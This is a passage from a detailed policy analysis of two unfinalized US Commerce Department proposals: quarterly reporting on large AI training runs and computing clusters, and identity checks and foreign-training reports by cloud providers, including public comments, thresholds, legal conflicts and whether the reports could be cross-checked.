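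Annual reports that looked only six months ahead could have left some planned runs unreported until after they ended. If reports were due only in January, the company in the example would not have had to mention its September run until January 2026, more than three months after finishing it. Semi-annual reports would have covered every planned run once before it started, although BIS might have waited six months to hear of an unplanned one. MIRI, one of the rule's firmest supporters, backed quarterly reports but set its minimum at one every six months, so Anthropic's request was just within what MIRI could accept. A semi-annual schedule with prompt notice of unplanned runs might have satisfied both.

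### The thresholds in chips and days

BIS kept the order's main figures but changed how it defined a cluster.

| | Executive Order 14110 (provisional) | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
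| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster site | A single datacenter | No such condition |

BIS did not explain the higher network figure, which would have exempted, for example, a cluster with a 200-gigabit network, however many chips it had. Dropping the single-datacenter condition widened the definition, because machines in two buildings could count as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. But the draft still refers to "data center networking", so a company might have disputed whether a long-distance link qualified. Chaudhry preferred the order's definition, with its lower network figure, for a registry of large clusters that the Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to create.

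A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second needs a million seconds, or about 12 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations if every chip works at full speed the whole time. At 40 percent of that maximum, a little above the 34 percent that Heim and colleagues assumed, the run takes 29 days.

Smaller clusters can do the same work more slowly. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), has a combined maximum of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold. At 40 percent of that maximum, it would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. The proposal would have required the developer to report the training run without requiring anyone to report the cluster. At the same 40 percent, about 8,000 of these chips could complete the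 run in a year.

This matters most if a developer fails to report its run, because BIS would then have no record of the cluster either. MIRI saw this risk and wanted cloud companies to tell BIS about customers who rented less than the threshold, since they might be renting small amounts to avoid reporting.

The totals also depend on what counts as an operation. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and BIS specified that each such step counts as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved a company's total. The cluster figure excludes the extra speed from "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips zeros, because chip makers often advertise that higher speed. But the draft does not specify the precision of the numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so either 50,000 or 100,000 chips might have met the cluster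 threshold, depending on which precision BIS used.

CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. SIIA wrote that the forum's members had agreed on the principles after the January survey, which suggests that companies did not all count the same way when they answered it.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 64 of the same chips would reach 10²³ operations in about 45 days. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that training at this scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a university laboratory or a small company could afford. The planned separate survey could therefore have covered very different organizations from those covered by the quarterly reports.

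It would also have had to define "primarily". Encode Justice compared a model whose training data are 60 percent biological with one whose data are 40 percent biological. If the second model is trained on twice as much data overall, its training data include a third more biological data than the first's, but the lower threshold does not apply to it if "primarily" means more than half. Encode Justice proposed either a stated percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and acknowledged that neither was ideal.

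### Where the draft was unclear

BIS's explanation of the rule sometimes conflicts with the text that would have bound companies, for example on narrow models. In its explanation, BIS wrote that training a dual-use foundation model triggers the duty to notify. A weather-forecasting model is not one, because it has a single use. But the binding text covers "any AI model training run" of sufficient size, which would include a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Courts generally start from the binding text, so a company training such a model would have been wise to notify BIS, even though most of the questions that followed would not have applied to it.

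The proposed text also applies the threshold to each training run, while the order applied it to all the operations used to train a model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a first long run and 3 × 10²⁵ more for fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ passes the order's threshold, but neither stage does so alone. BIS's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether the two stages would count as one run or two. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

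The draft rule might also have missed clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, whereas the draft covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession", which are all events. A company that had finished its cluster in 2023 could have argued that it would do none of these after the rule took effect, unless it bought more chips for the cluster. BIS evidently meant to include such companies, because it wrote in its explanation that those that "have developed" large clusters would have to report. Read strictly, though, the rule would have left out the clusters most likely to be training large models in its first months.

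CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce raised the related question of whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter for as long as it ran. CCIA suggested a short statement that the cluster was still in operation. BIS had already promised a similar "simple notification" in its explanation for companies with nothing new to report, but the regulation itself provides only for notices of no activity.

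The draft does not define "possession," so it is also unclear what a developer that rented an entire cluster for a year would have had to report. The developer would decide what ran on the machines, while the cloud company would keep the building and the hardware. If a lease counted as possession, the developer would have had to report both its run and the cluster, and the cloud company would also have had to report the cluster if it had acquired the hardware after the rule took effect. If a lease did not count, the developer would have reported only the run. Chaudhry proposed that developers always name the hardware they used, which would have made the meaning of "possession" less important.

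The browser maker Mozilla (2024) asked what would happen to an American programmer who contributed in their spare time to an open-source AI project that later passed the threshold, since they might not know who ran the project or what it was planning. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, added that open-source projects often have no clear owner, so it might be impossible to say who owned the weights. But the draft applied to whoever was "conducting" the run, which does not naturally describe a volunteer who submits code. A run of this size also requires thousands of expensive chips for months, so some identifiable organization would almost certainly be paying for them. BIS could have resolved this concern by adding a sentence to the final rule.

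Mozilla's question about what counts as planning a run was harder to answer. A start-up may sketch a very large model without having the money to train it, and the draft does not state whether that is a plan. The draft borrows a definition of "knowledge" from the export-control rules, but the word appears in none of the duties. A test based on commitment, such as a signed contract for the chips or a board-approved budget, would have been easier to apply. But it would also have given BIS less warning, because companies may make these commitments only shortly before they start training.

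### How many companies and models would have qualified

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, counting models and clusters together. To show that hardly any models in use had passed 10²⁶ operations, BIS cited the dataset by Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. By April 2024, they had identified 81 models above 10²³ operations and another 86 that might be above that level.

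Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Trump had revoked the order a month before the release, but xAI had probably done much of the training by then. If BIS had finalized the rule in 2024, Grok-3 could well have been the first publicly known model to require a report.

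By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ operations. It estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶, but it had too little information to estimate several others. The number has almost certainly grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its less aggressive scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one. Its central projection for the start of 2030 was more than 200. These projections extrapolate from past trends and leave out models that companies never announce, which the rule would have covered.

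BIS expected the number of companies to rise and wrote that updating the thresholds might limit the increase. Commenters disagreed about whether to raise or lower them. Mozilla wanted a review at least every six months so that the rule would continue to cover only the most advanced models, which in practice means raising the threshold. MIRI thought BIS might have to lower it. By MIRI's figures, better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many, well below the threshold.

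Which of them was right depends on the purpose of the reports. If BIS wanted to know what the leading companies were doing, it had to raise the threshold as computing became cheaper. If it wanted to know who could build a model that helped with biological weapons, it had to keep the threshold where it was or lower it, and accept many more reports. BIS gave both purposes in its explanation and did not choose between them.

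The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to measure performance instead of operations, as the AI Safety Institute had done in draft guidance. It argued that a model trained with less computation but better methods could be more dangerous than a larger one. The supporters largely accepted the criticism. MIRI called computation an imperfect proxy but the best available, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported it as an interim measure. The supporters had the better argument on advance notice, since nobody can measure the performance of a model that does not exist yet. But BIS could have used both measures, with operations for planned runs and test scores for finished models that had stayed below the threshold.

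### The cost of reporting and the safety of the reports

The three trade associations divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year by 15 companies and got about 333 hours per company, or 83 hours a quarter. All three thought this far too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber of Commerce, after consulting its members, said a report would need staff from the computing, modeling and testing teams, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing power, and the legal department. The Center for AI Policy, however, agreed with BIS that the cost was minimal compared with the cost of developing such models.

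The center's judgment is convincing on cost. Even at ten times BIS's figure, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees, while the chips and other hardware for a cluster like Colossus cost billions of dollars. SIIA's concern about start-ups also seems misplaced, because a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations is not small by ordinary standards. The associations had a better case on the deadlines, because thirty days is a short time for several departments to agree on technical answers when a willful failure to comply is a crime.

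SIIA's complaints about the questions are also a rare indication of what BIS asked in its January survey. SIIA wanted BIS to reconsider the benchmarks it collected on models' general performance, because developers could game them and would soon move on to others. It wanted room to explain that companies build some safeguards into applications instead of the model itself. It also thought BIS should focus less on whether a company would "pause" development, and should recognize that outside testers do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. SIIA did not quote the survey, but BIS had probably asked about all of these subjects.

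Supporters and critics agreed that e-mail was a poor way to send such information. SIIA warned that if a company e-mailed an encrypted file and then its password, anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal like one the government's cybersecurity agency already used. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing service. The trade associations also wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had already promised to keep the reports confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so this would mostly have clarified an existing protection.

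Commenters agreed less about who else in the government should see the reports. MIRI wanted BIS to sort the information by sensitivity, giving training secrets and the location of model weights the strictest protection but passing the results of dangerous-capability tests to the AI Safety Institute. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, went further and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house for safety information. OpenAI, according to Bullock, wanted BIS to use the reports only to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Wider sharing would have made the reports more useful, since the institute had more expertise in testing models than BIS, which mainly handles export controls and industry surveys, but it would also have increased the number of places from which someone could steal them.

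Several supporters doubted that companies would always report fully. Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS all proposed a channel for employees to contact BIS directly, and Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview some employees every quarter. These proposals would have given BIS a second source on what an outside computer owner knows least about, such as whether a company had left out a worrying test result.

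The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, also argued that the rule put companies' proprietary information at risk. Bullock rejected the foundation's legal argument that the rule misused emergency powers. He noted that the developers who had commented, who would have been best placed to sue, did not object to mandatory reporting itself. At the end of October 2024, he expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. A statute would have ended the dispute over the Defense Production Act and made the reports harder for a new president to cancel.

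## The proposed identity checks and training reports by cloud providers

On 29 January 2024, three days after BIS sent its survey to developers, Commerce proposed a rule for cloud providers. The rule, which was never finalized, would have added sections 7.300 to 7.310 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It would have required providers to check the identity of foreign customers and to report on those who trained very large AI models.

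### A rule against hackers, with AI added later

The identity checks came before the training reports. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), wrote that it closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks by cloud providers, exemptions for providers that already had good safeguards, and a power to restrict the accounts of hackers and their suppliers.

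Commerce asked the public for ideas on the identity checks on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments. Respondents said that providers had no uniform practice for new accounts but normally asked for an e-mail address and a means of payment. Many wanted providers to be free to match the checks to the risk, and some doubted that any check would work against skilled attackers. Commerce had not yet published a draft rule when Order 14110 added requirements for checks by foreign resellers and reports on AI training.

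Because the AI reports were part of a rule about hacking, they depended on whether a model could help with cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not have required a report.

### The customer identification program

Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program, a procedure for collecting and verifying information about its customers' identities. The provider would first have had to determine whether an applicant, and everyone who owned or controlled it, was a US person. If all of them were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account. Otherwise, the provider would have had to verify the identity of the foreign customer or owner and keep records.

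The proposal was inconsistent about what information providers would have to collect from every prospective customer. In its explanation, the Department of Commerce wrote that they had to collect a minimum set of data from all of them, much the same details that Order 14110 listed for resellers' records. The draft regulation, which would have been the binding text, required providers to collect this set only from foreign customers and foreign owners. From other applicants, providers had to collect whatever they needed to decide whether the applicant was foreign, and they had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. On either reading, providers would have had to ask every new customer for some information, but the draft regulation gave them more choice about how much.

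The draft's identity checks also covered companies' beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercised substantial control over a customer, or who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. If a foreigner held 30 percent of an American start-up, the provider would have had to verify that shareholder's identity before opening the start-up's account.

Providers could verify identity with documents, other methods, or both, as long as they reasonably believed they knew who the person was. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought, after reading the comments, that checking them would be unduly burdensome. A program also had to state when the provider would refuse or close an account, and what an honest customer who failed the check could do about it.

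The draft was unclear about whether a customer could start work before the check was complete. One paragraph required verification before the account opened, while another called for terms on which a customer might use an account during verification. BSA, a trade association for software companies, urged Commerce to allow early access so that customers would not turn to foreign providers that offered it immediately (BSA 2024).

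### Resellers, certificates and restrictions

American resellers counted as providers, though they could adopt the program of the company whose capacity they sold. Commerce planned to regulate foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A provider could do business only with foreign resellers that had their own identification programs, and had to give Commerce a copy of any reseller's program within ten days of a request. A provider that received evidence that a reseller was failing to carry out its program had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. BSA objected that providers cannot see enough of a reseller's business to judge whether it is making a good-faith effort.

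Every year, providers would have had to certify their own programs and those of their foreign resellers. The certificate had to include:

- the number of the provider's customers and a description of its foreign business;
- a list of its foreign resellers;
- the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity it had not verified;
- the tools with which it detected hacking and large AI training runs.

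BSA thought customer numbers would not help catch hackers, and that providers should have to report only significant changes. Commerce had a better reason to ask for the list of resellers. It admitted it could not estimate how many foreign resellers existed, because providers treat that information as confidential.

A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by running an abuse deterrence program, meaning procedures for spotting warning signs of hacking and responding to them. The Secretary of Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and worked with other providers to detect attacks. The draft set no deadline for a decision, and the Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology saw potential in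 the exemption but asked for a list of the elements a program must include, time for providers to set up their programs, and a fair procedure for revoking exemptions.

The Secretary could also forbid or set conditions on accounts. This power covered foreign persons who repeatedly obtained or offered US services for hacking, and people in countries where a significant number of others did so. A restriction could last 365 days, and the Secretary could extend it. Commerce wrote in its explanation that restrictions would take effect after 30 days, but the regulation gave providers 180 days to apply them. Either delay would have made the power nearly useless against a hacker who changes servers quickly, though the power would have worked better against an established reseller.

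### Reports on foreign training runs

The proposed AI reporting requirement, section 7.308, applied even to providers exempt from the identity checks. A provider had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

Commerce's explanation goes little beyond the order's minimum of the customer's identity and the existence of the run, but the draft regulation asked for much more. A report had to contain the same kinds of identifying data as the identity checks, including the name of the customer's ultimate beneficial owner. For the training run, the provider had to give:

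- the estimated number of computational operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of AI chip mainly used;
- policies for protecting the model's weights;
- any security incident in the past four years that had given someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

A provider could answer the question about chips from its own records and could estimate the number of operations from the size and length of the rental. It would have had to ask the customer about protection of the weights and past security incidents. BIS's later proposal for quarterly reports did not cover companies organized abroad, so the cloud provider would have been the government's main source of information about them.

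The provider would have had 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. If a foreign company had signed a contract on 1 March for a training run in June, the provider's report would have been due on 16 March. The provider would also have had 15 days to answer any request from Commerce for more information, and 15 days to correct any mistake it discovered.

For a sale through a foreign reseller on 1 March, the reseller would have had to report to the provider by 16 March, and the provider to Commerce by 31 March. If the reseller first learned of the customer's plans on 10 April, it would have had until 25 April to tell the provider, but the provider's deadline would already have passed because its 30 days ran from the transaction. Commerce could have fixed this by counting the provider's 30 days from the reseller's discovery.

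### What a provider had to know

Commerce took its definition of "knowledge" from the export-control rules. The definition covers both certainty and "reason to know", meaning awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids learning the facts. If the definition had covered only certainty, a provider could have avoided the duty by never asking its largest foreign customers what they were doing.

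The definition does not clearly require providers to search for training runs. A provider with no warning signs would have had nothing to report, though it could not have ignored a training plan that its sales team had received from a customer. Other passages suggest a heavier duty. Commerce wrote in its explanation that a provider would break the rule by failing to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about, and "should know" can cover carelessness. Providers would also have had to state in the annual certificate what tools they used to detect large training runs, which implies that they were expected to have some.

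The draft rule covered models that could aid or automate some aspect of malicious cyber activity and had either the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or other "technical parameters of concern". Commerce's examples of such activity included finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation, and social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in a note to clients, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that this definition could cover all sufficiently large models. Privacy advocates at the Center for Democracy & Technology went further, arguing that almost any model that generates text or images could help with disinformation.

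Commerce planned to narrow the definition by publishing technical conditions, such as an amount of computation, in separate "interpretive rules". It had not issued them by 29 April 2024, the last day for comments, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024). It does not appear to have published any later, and there was no final rule for them to interpret. The draft regulation did not repeat the order's provisional thresholds, and BSA asked Commerce to include the threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in the rule.

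The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, also objected to the procedure. An agency may issue interpretive rules without inviting comments because they only explain existing duties. The coalition believed that technical conditions deciding which transactions a provider had to report would create a new duty. Commerce had called its future determinations "binding", which helps the coalition's case. Commerce had invited comments on the definition and the process for updating it, but nobody could comment on a threshold it had not yet proposed.

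### Hard cases

An American shell company with a foreign owner counts as a US person, but the identity checks would still have covered its owner through the 25 percent test. The AI report probably would have covered the owner too, because it applied to transactions "on behalf of" a foreign person and had to name any foreign beneficial owner. However, the draft leaves unclear whether foreign ownership alone was enough to require a report, or whether the company had to be acting for its owner in that transaction.

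The ownership test could also have missed a company owned entirely by foreigners. If five foreigners each held 20 percent, none would have reached the 25 percent threshold. The provider would then have had to decide whether any of them exercised "substantial control", a term that Commerce left undefined and asked the public to comment on.

Commerce stated that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider was not a US provider, as commenters had requested in 2021. An Irish subsidiary that rented out its own machines in Dublin would therefore have had no duty to check its customers' identities or report their training runs. But if it held an account with its American parent and resold the parent's capacity, it would have met the definition of a foreign reseller, and both duties would have applied. A foreign branch, which is legally part of the American company, would still have been covered.

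Suppose a foreign company rents 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that this is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the cluster exceeds the order's provisional threshold. The provider cannot read the customer's code, but it knows the size and length of the rental. The draft, read literally, covered this rental even if the customer only wanted to run a finished chatbot, because the transaction "could result" in training.

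One of the draft's examples suggests a narrower reading. An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, and the transaction is reportable because the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to use the credits to train a covered model. If intention mattered, the size of a rental might not have been enough by itself to require a report, though a provider that deliberately avoided asking would have taken a risk. Commerce asked commenters which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training such a model. A specified rental size would have been an obvious choice, since providers could check it without looking at the customer's work.

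In another example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building. The company, not the building's owner, has to report the training.

### The number of firms and the cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of providers operating in the United States. The higher figure adds all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought a different census category, with over 17,000 firms in web hosting and data processing, was a closer match, but that category also includes firms that only process data for others and are not IaaS providers.

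Commerce estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, an average of about $11,000 per firm in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one. For the high estimate, it assumed that a firm would spend about 330 hours a year checking 1,000 new accounts, at 20 minutes each. It also allowed 20 minutes for a report on an AI training run. That seems far too short to cover four years of a customer's security incidents, even if few providers would ever have had to file such a report.

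The coalition called the estimates unrealistic. It cited a survey in which banks put the cost of a single customer review at $500 to $4,500, and one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and over $1 million to set up a program. The member's estimate is more useful because banks look for money laundering, which can require a much deeper inquiry than establishing who a customer is. Elsewhere in its comment, the coalition doubted that banking rules were a useful comparison for cloud services.

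### Would the checks have stopped anyone?

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on its proposal, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Many critics supported the proposal's aim but doubted its method. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government should keep foreign hackers off American servers, but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. CCIA (2024) had "serious concerns" about whether the identity checks would meet their objectives.

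Opponents of the identity checks drew their best evidence from the government's own advisers. In September 2023, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry, concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted this finding at length and added that attackers could open accounts with stolen identities, break into honest customers' accounts, or move to providers abroad.

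For small servers, the critics had the stronger argument. Commerce could reply that it also wanted the records for investigations, since a customer who gives a false name can still leave a real payment trail or a login address that links one attack to another. But Commerce offered no data on how often this would happen, and acknowledged that it could not calculate the rule's benefits precisely enough to compare them with its costs.

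Their objection is much weaker for large training runs. A hacker can rent a small server with a stolen credit card, but not 100,000 advanced chips. Few companies can supply such a cluster, and they normally negotiate with the customer first. BSA accepted that identity checks could play "an important role" in the government's AI policy if the checks focused on the most capable models.

This difference supports BSA's proposal to split the rule in two. In a joint letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others, CCIA also asked Commerce to deal with AI separately and to rely more on abuse deterrence programs. A separate AI rule could have applied to a small number of very large rentals, without waiting for Commerce to settle how a web host should check the owner of a blog. One reason to keep the two parts together is that both needed information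 about who the customer was.

### Privacy and the reach of the checks

The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, objected that the rule would in practice affect Americans, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The draft largely supports this objection. It did not require providers to verify the identity of US persons, but it required diligence about anyone who claimed to be one. A provider that feared a fine of $250,000 or more per violation might well have asked all its customers for documents.

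The draft counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, along with citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Boston would have qualified whatever their immigration status. The Center for Democracy & Technology overlooked this when it pointed out that few documents prove citizenship or permanent residence, and that a driver's license does not. Providers would still have needed some evidence of where a customer was, and the center was right that the draft did not explain what evidence would be enough. The center also asked Commerce to make providers promptly destroy documents after confirming that a customer was a US person. Commerce could easily have adopted this proposal, since it had already asked for comments on secure deletion.

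The proposal posed a greater risk to foreign customers, because providers would have kept their data for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. The Global Network Initiative warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that this stored personal data would attract hackers and government demands. BSA wanted a limit of 90 days. Commerce defended two years as the time investigators might need. Under a 90-day limit, providers would already have deleted the records of an attacker discovered four months after leaving. Neither side offered figures on how long investigations usually take.

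The rule might also have reached services that few people would call infrastructure. It covered products on which a customer could run software that was "not predefined", and Commerce's explanation expressly included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay users' internet traffic. Customers of these services often cannot install their own software, so the coalition had good reason to ask for a clearer definition. It also feared that the rule could include blogs and even websites with a comment box, but that reading is strained because writing a comment is not running software.

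### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection was that the AI reports might violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act forbids companies that offer the public computer storage or processing to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies and the customer's consent. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that IaaS providers fit the act's description of such companies almost exactly, so the draft would have required them to report what the act forbade them to disclose. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

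Commerce based the reports on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which is older and more general than the 1986 act. Courts usually give priority to a later and more specific law, and Congress could have added an exception for presidential emergencies to the 1986 act but did not. The Center for Democracy & Technology and BSA raised the same objection. The draft does not address it, and Commerce never published an answer because it never issued a final rule.

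The identity checks did not have this defect, because they mainly required providers to keep records that investigators could later subpoena. For the AI reports, Commerce could have tried to rely on the consent exception by requiring providers to include permission to report in their contracts with foreign customers. Opponents would probably have argued that consent is not real when the government makes it a condition of service.

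BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own use of computing power above a set amount, and that providers only check that they had done so. This would also have addressed its other main complaint, that providers lack much of the information the draft required. BSA wrote that many providers deliberately limit their access to customers' data, sometimes to comply with contracts or local laws. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition likewise wanted to let providers rely on what customers certified about their models.

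Self-reporting would have avoided most of the legal conflict, but the government would have had to rely on the foreign customer's word about the training run. It would also have had little power to punish a false report by a company with no assets or staff in the United States. Under BSA's plan, though, the provider would still have had to know which customers had passed the threshold, and it could have refused service to those that had not reported. For a developer in the middle of a training run, the threat of losing service might have been a stronger incentive than a fine.

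## Whether the two sets of reports could have been checked against each other

If both drafts had become final unchanged, the government would seldom have had reports from both the developer and the cloud provider on a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ computational operations, three times the threshold. It could therefore seldom have checked one account of such a run against the other.

The table assumes a cluster of 120,000 chips, each capable of up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Their combined maximum of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second is above the cluster threshold, and at 40 percent of that speed they finish the run in about 72 days. The table also assumes that Commerce had applied the order's provisional thresholds to provider reports and that the owner acquired the cluster after the rules took effect. In the last row, the developer divides the run equally among four providers and rents 30,000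 chips from each.

| Who trains the model, and where | Developer report | Provider report | Cluster report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer on a cluster rented from a US provider | Yes | None, if the developer and its owners are all US persons | From the provider, which need not name the developer |
| A US developer on its own cluster | Yes | None, because there is no outside provider | From the developer |
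| A developer organized abroad, on a cluster rented from a US provider | None | Yes, if the provider knows or has reason to know of the run | From the provider, which need not name the developer |
| A developer organized abroad, buying a US provider's capacity through a foreign reseller | None | Yes, starting with the reseller and passed on by the provider | From the provider, which need not name the reseller or the developer |
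| A US developer dividing the run among four US providers | Yes, if the four parts count as one run | None | None, unless a provider's 30,000 chips belong to a larger cluster |

No row in the table has both a developer report and a provider report, because each draft rule excluded almost everyone the other covered. If an American developer training on rented machines had failed to report, BIS would have known only that a large cluster existed, and it might not have known that if the developer had split the training run among four providers.

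A few arrangements could have led to both kinds of report on the same training run. In one example from the Department of Commerce, an American company trains a model for a foreign client and has to report the run as a provider. It would also have had to notify BIS as a developer, because it was a US person conducting a run above the threshold. But both reports would have come from the same company, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that either was accurate.

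BIS could have checked the reports against each other better if a foreign AI company's Delaware subsidiary had rented an American cluster to train a model for its parent. The subsidiary would have had to file a developer report because it was a US person. The cloud company would have had to file a provider report because the transaction was on behalf of a foreign person. BIS would then have had reports on the same training run from two separate companies.

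### What a cluster report could have shown

A cluster's total computing power limits how many operations it can perform in a given time. Suppose a developer told BIS that it had completed the run on its own cluster in 20 days. Even at full speed, the cluster could have performed only about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, fewer than the run required. The developer would have had to have given a wrong figure or used other machines. BIS could have made this check only if it had asked for the cluster's computing power, which the draft regulation did not require owners to state.

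A developer that left out a run would have been harder to catch. In a 91-day quarter, the same cluster could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of its maximum speed, enough for a run well above the threshold. But the developer might have used the cluster to train several smaller models, or to run a finished model for its customers.

BIS could have asked the developer to account for everything the cluster had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar method for treaty inspectors, who would measure all the operations or chip-hours on a cluster and check that declared uses explained nearly all of them. This check is harder because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips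 had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

At that ratio, the chips would perform 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations for a declared run of 3 × 10²⁶. The difference of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is large enough to hide a second reportable run. BIS's draft did not specify whether repeated calculations counted, so a developer and BIS could also have disagreed about whether a run had passed the threshold if it took 8 × 10²⁵ operations without repeats and 1.2 × 10²⁶ with them.

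When a cloud company owned the cluster, BIS could have asked who was renting it. The draft rule in the Federal Register let BIS question anyone who had notified it of a cluster, and did not limit the questions to the listed topics. The answers could have given BIS a second account of an American developer's training run without a change to either rule. BIS might have needed a subpoena to avoid a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows subpoenas. The notice does not indicate that BIS planned to ask cloud companies who was renting their clusters.

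### Obstacles inside Commerce

Both sets of reports would have gone to the Commerce Department, but probably to different offices within BIS. The contact for the quarterly reports worked in the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security. Under the provider draft, people would have reported violations to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. The same under secretary headed both offices, so the division would have been more of an inconvenience than a barrier to comparing the reports.

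The difference in legal bases was a more serious problem. Developer and cluster reports relied on the DPA's power to study industry, while provider reports relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). If BIS had used answers from an industry study to investigate a cloud company, critics could have argued that it was no longer studying the industry.

The reporting schedules also differed. If the Delaware subsidiary had signed its contract on 1 March for a run in June, the provider's report would have been due on 16 March, the subsidiary's first notice on 15 April, and its detailed answers perhaps five weeks later. BIS could have waited for those answers, but it would also have had to work out which reports described the same run, because neither draft gave runs or clusters an identifying number. Commerce also planned to set the technical conditions for provider reports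 separately, so a run could have met one threshold but not the other.

The DPA and BIS's own rules protected developer and cluster reports from disclosure, while the draft rule for cloud providers contained no similar protection for provider reports. BIS staff could presumably have read both sets. But if they had found a discrepancy, they could not have freely shown the provider what its customer had reported.

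The draft rule for cloud providers would have let Commerce consider any information "otherwise obtained by or made available to the Department" when assessing a provider's compliance. That wording is broad enough to include a developer's report, and it is the closest either draft comes to allowing a comparison.

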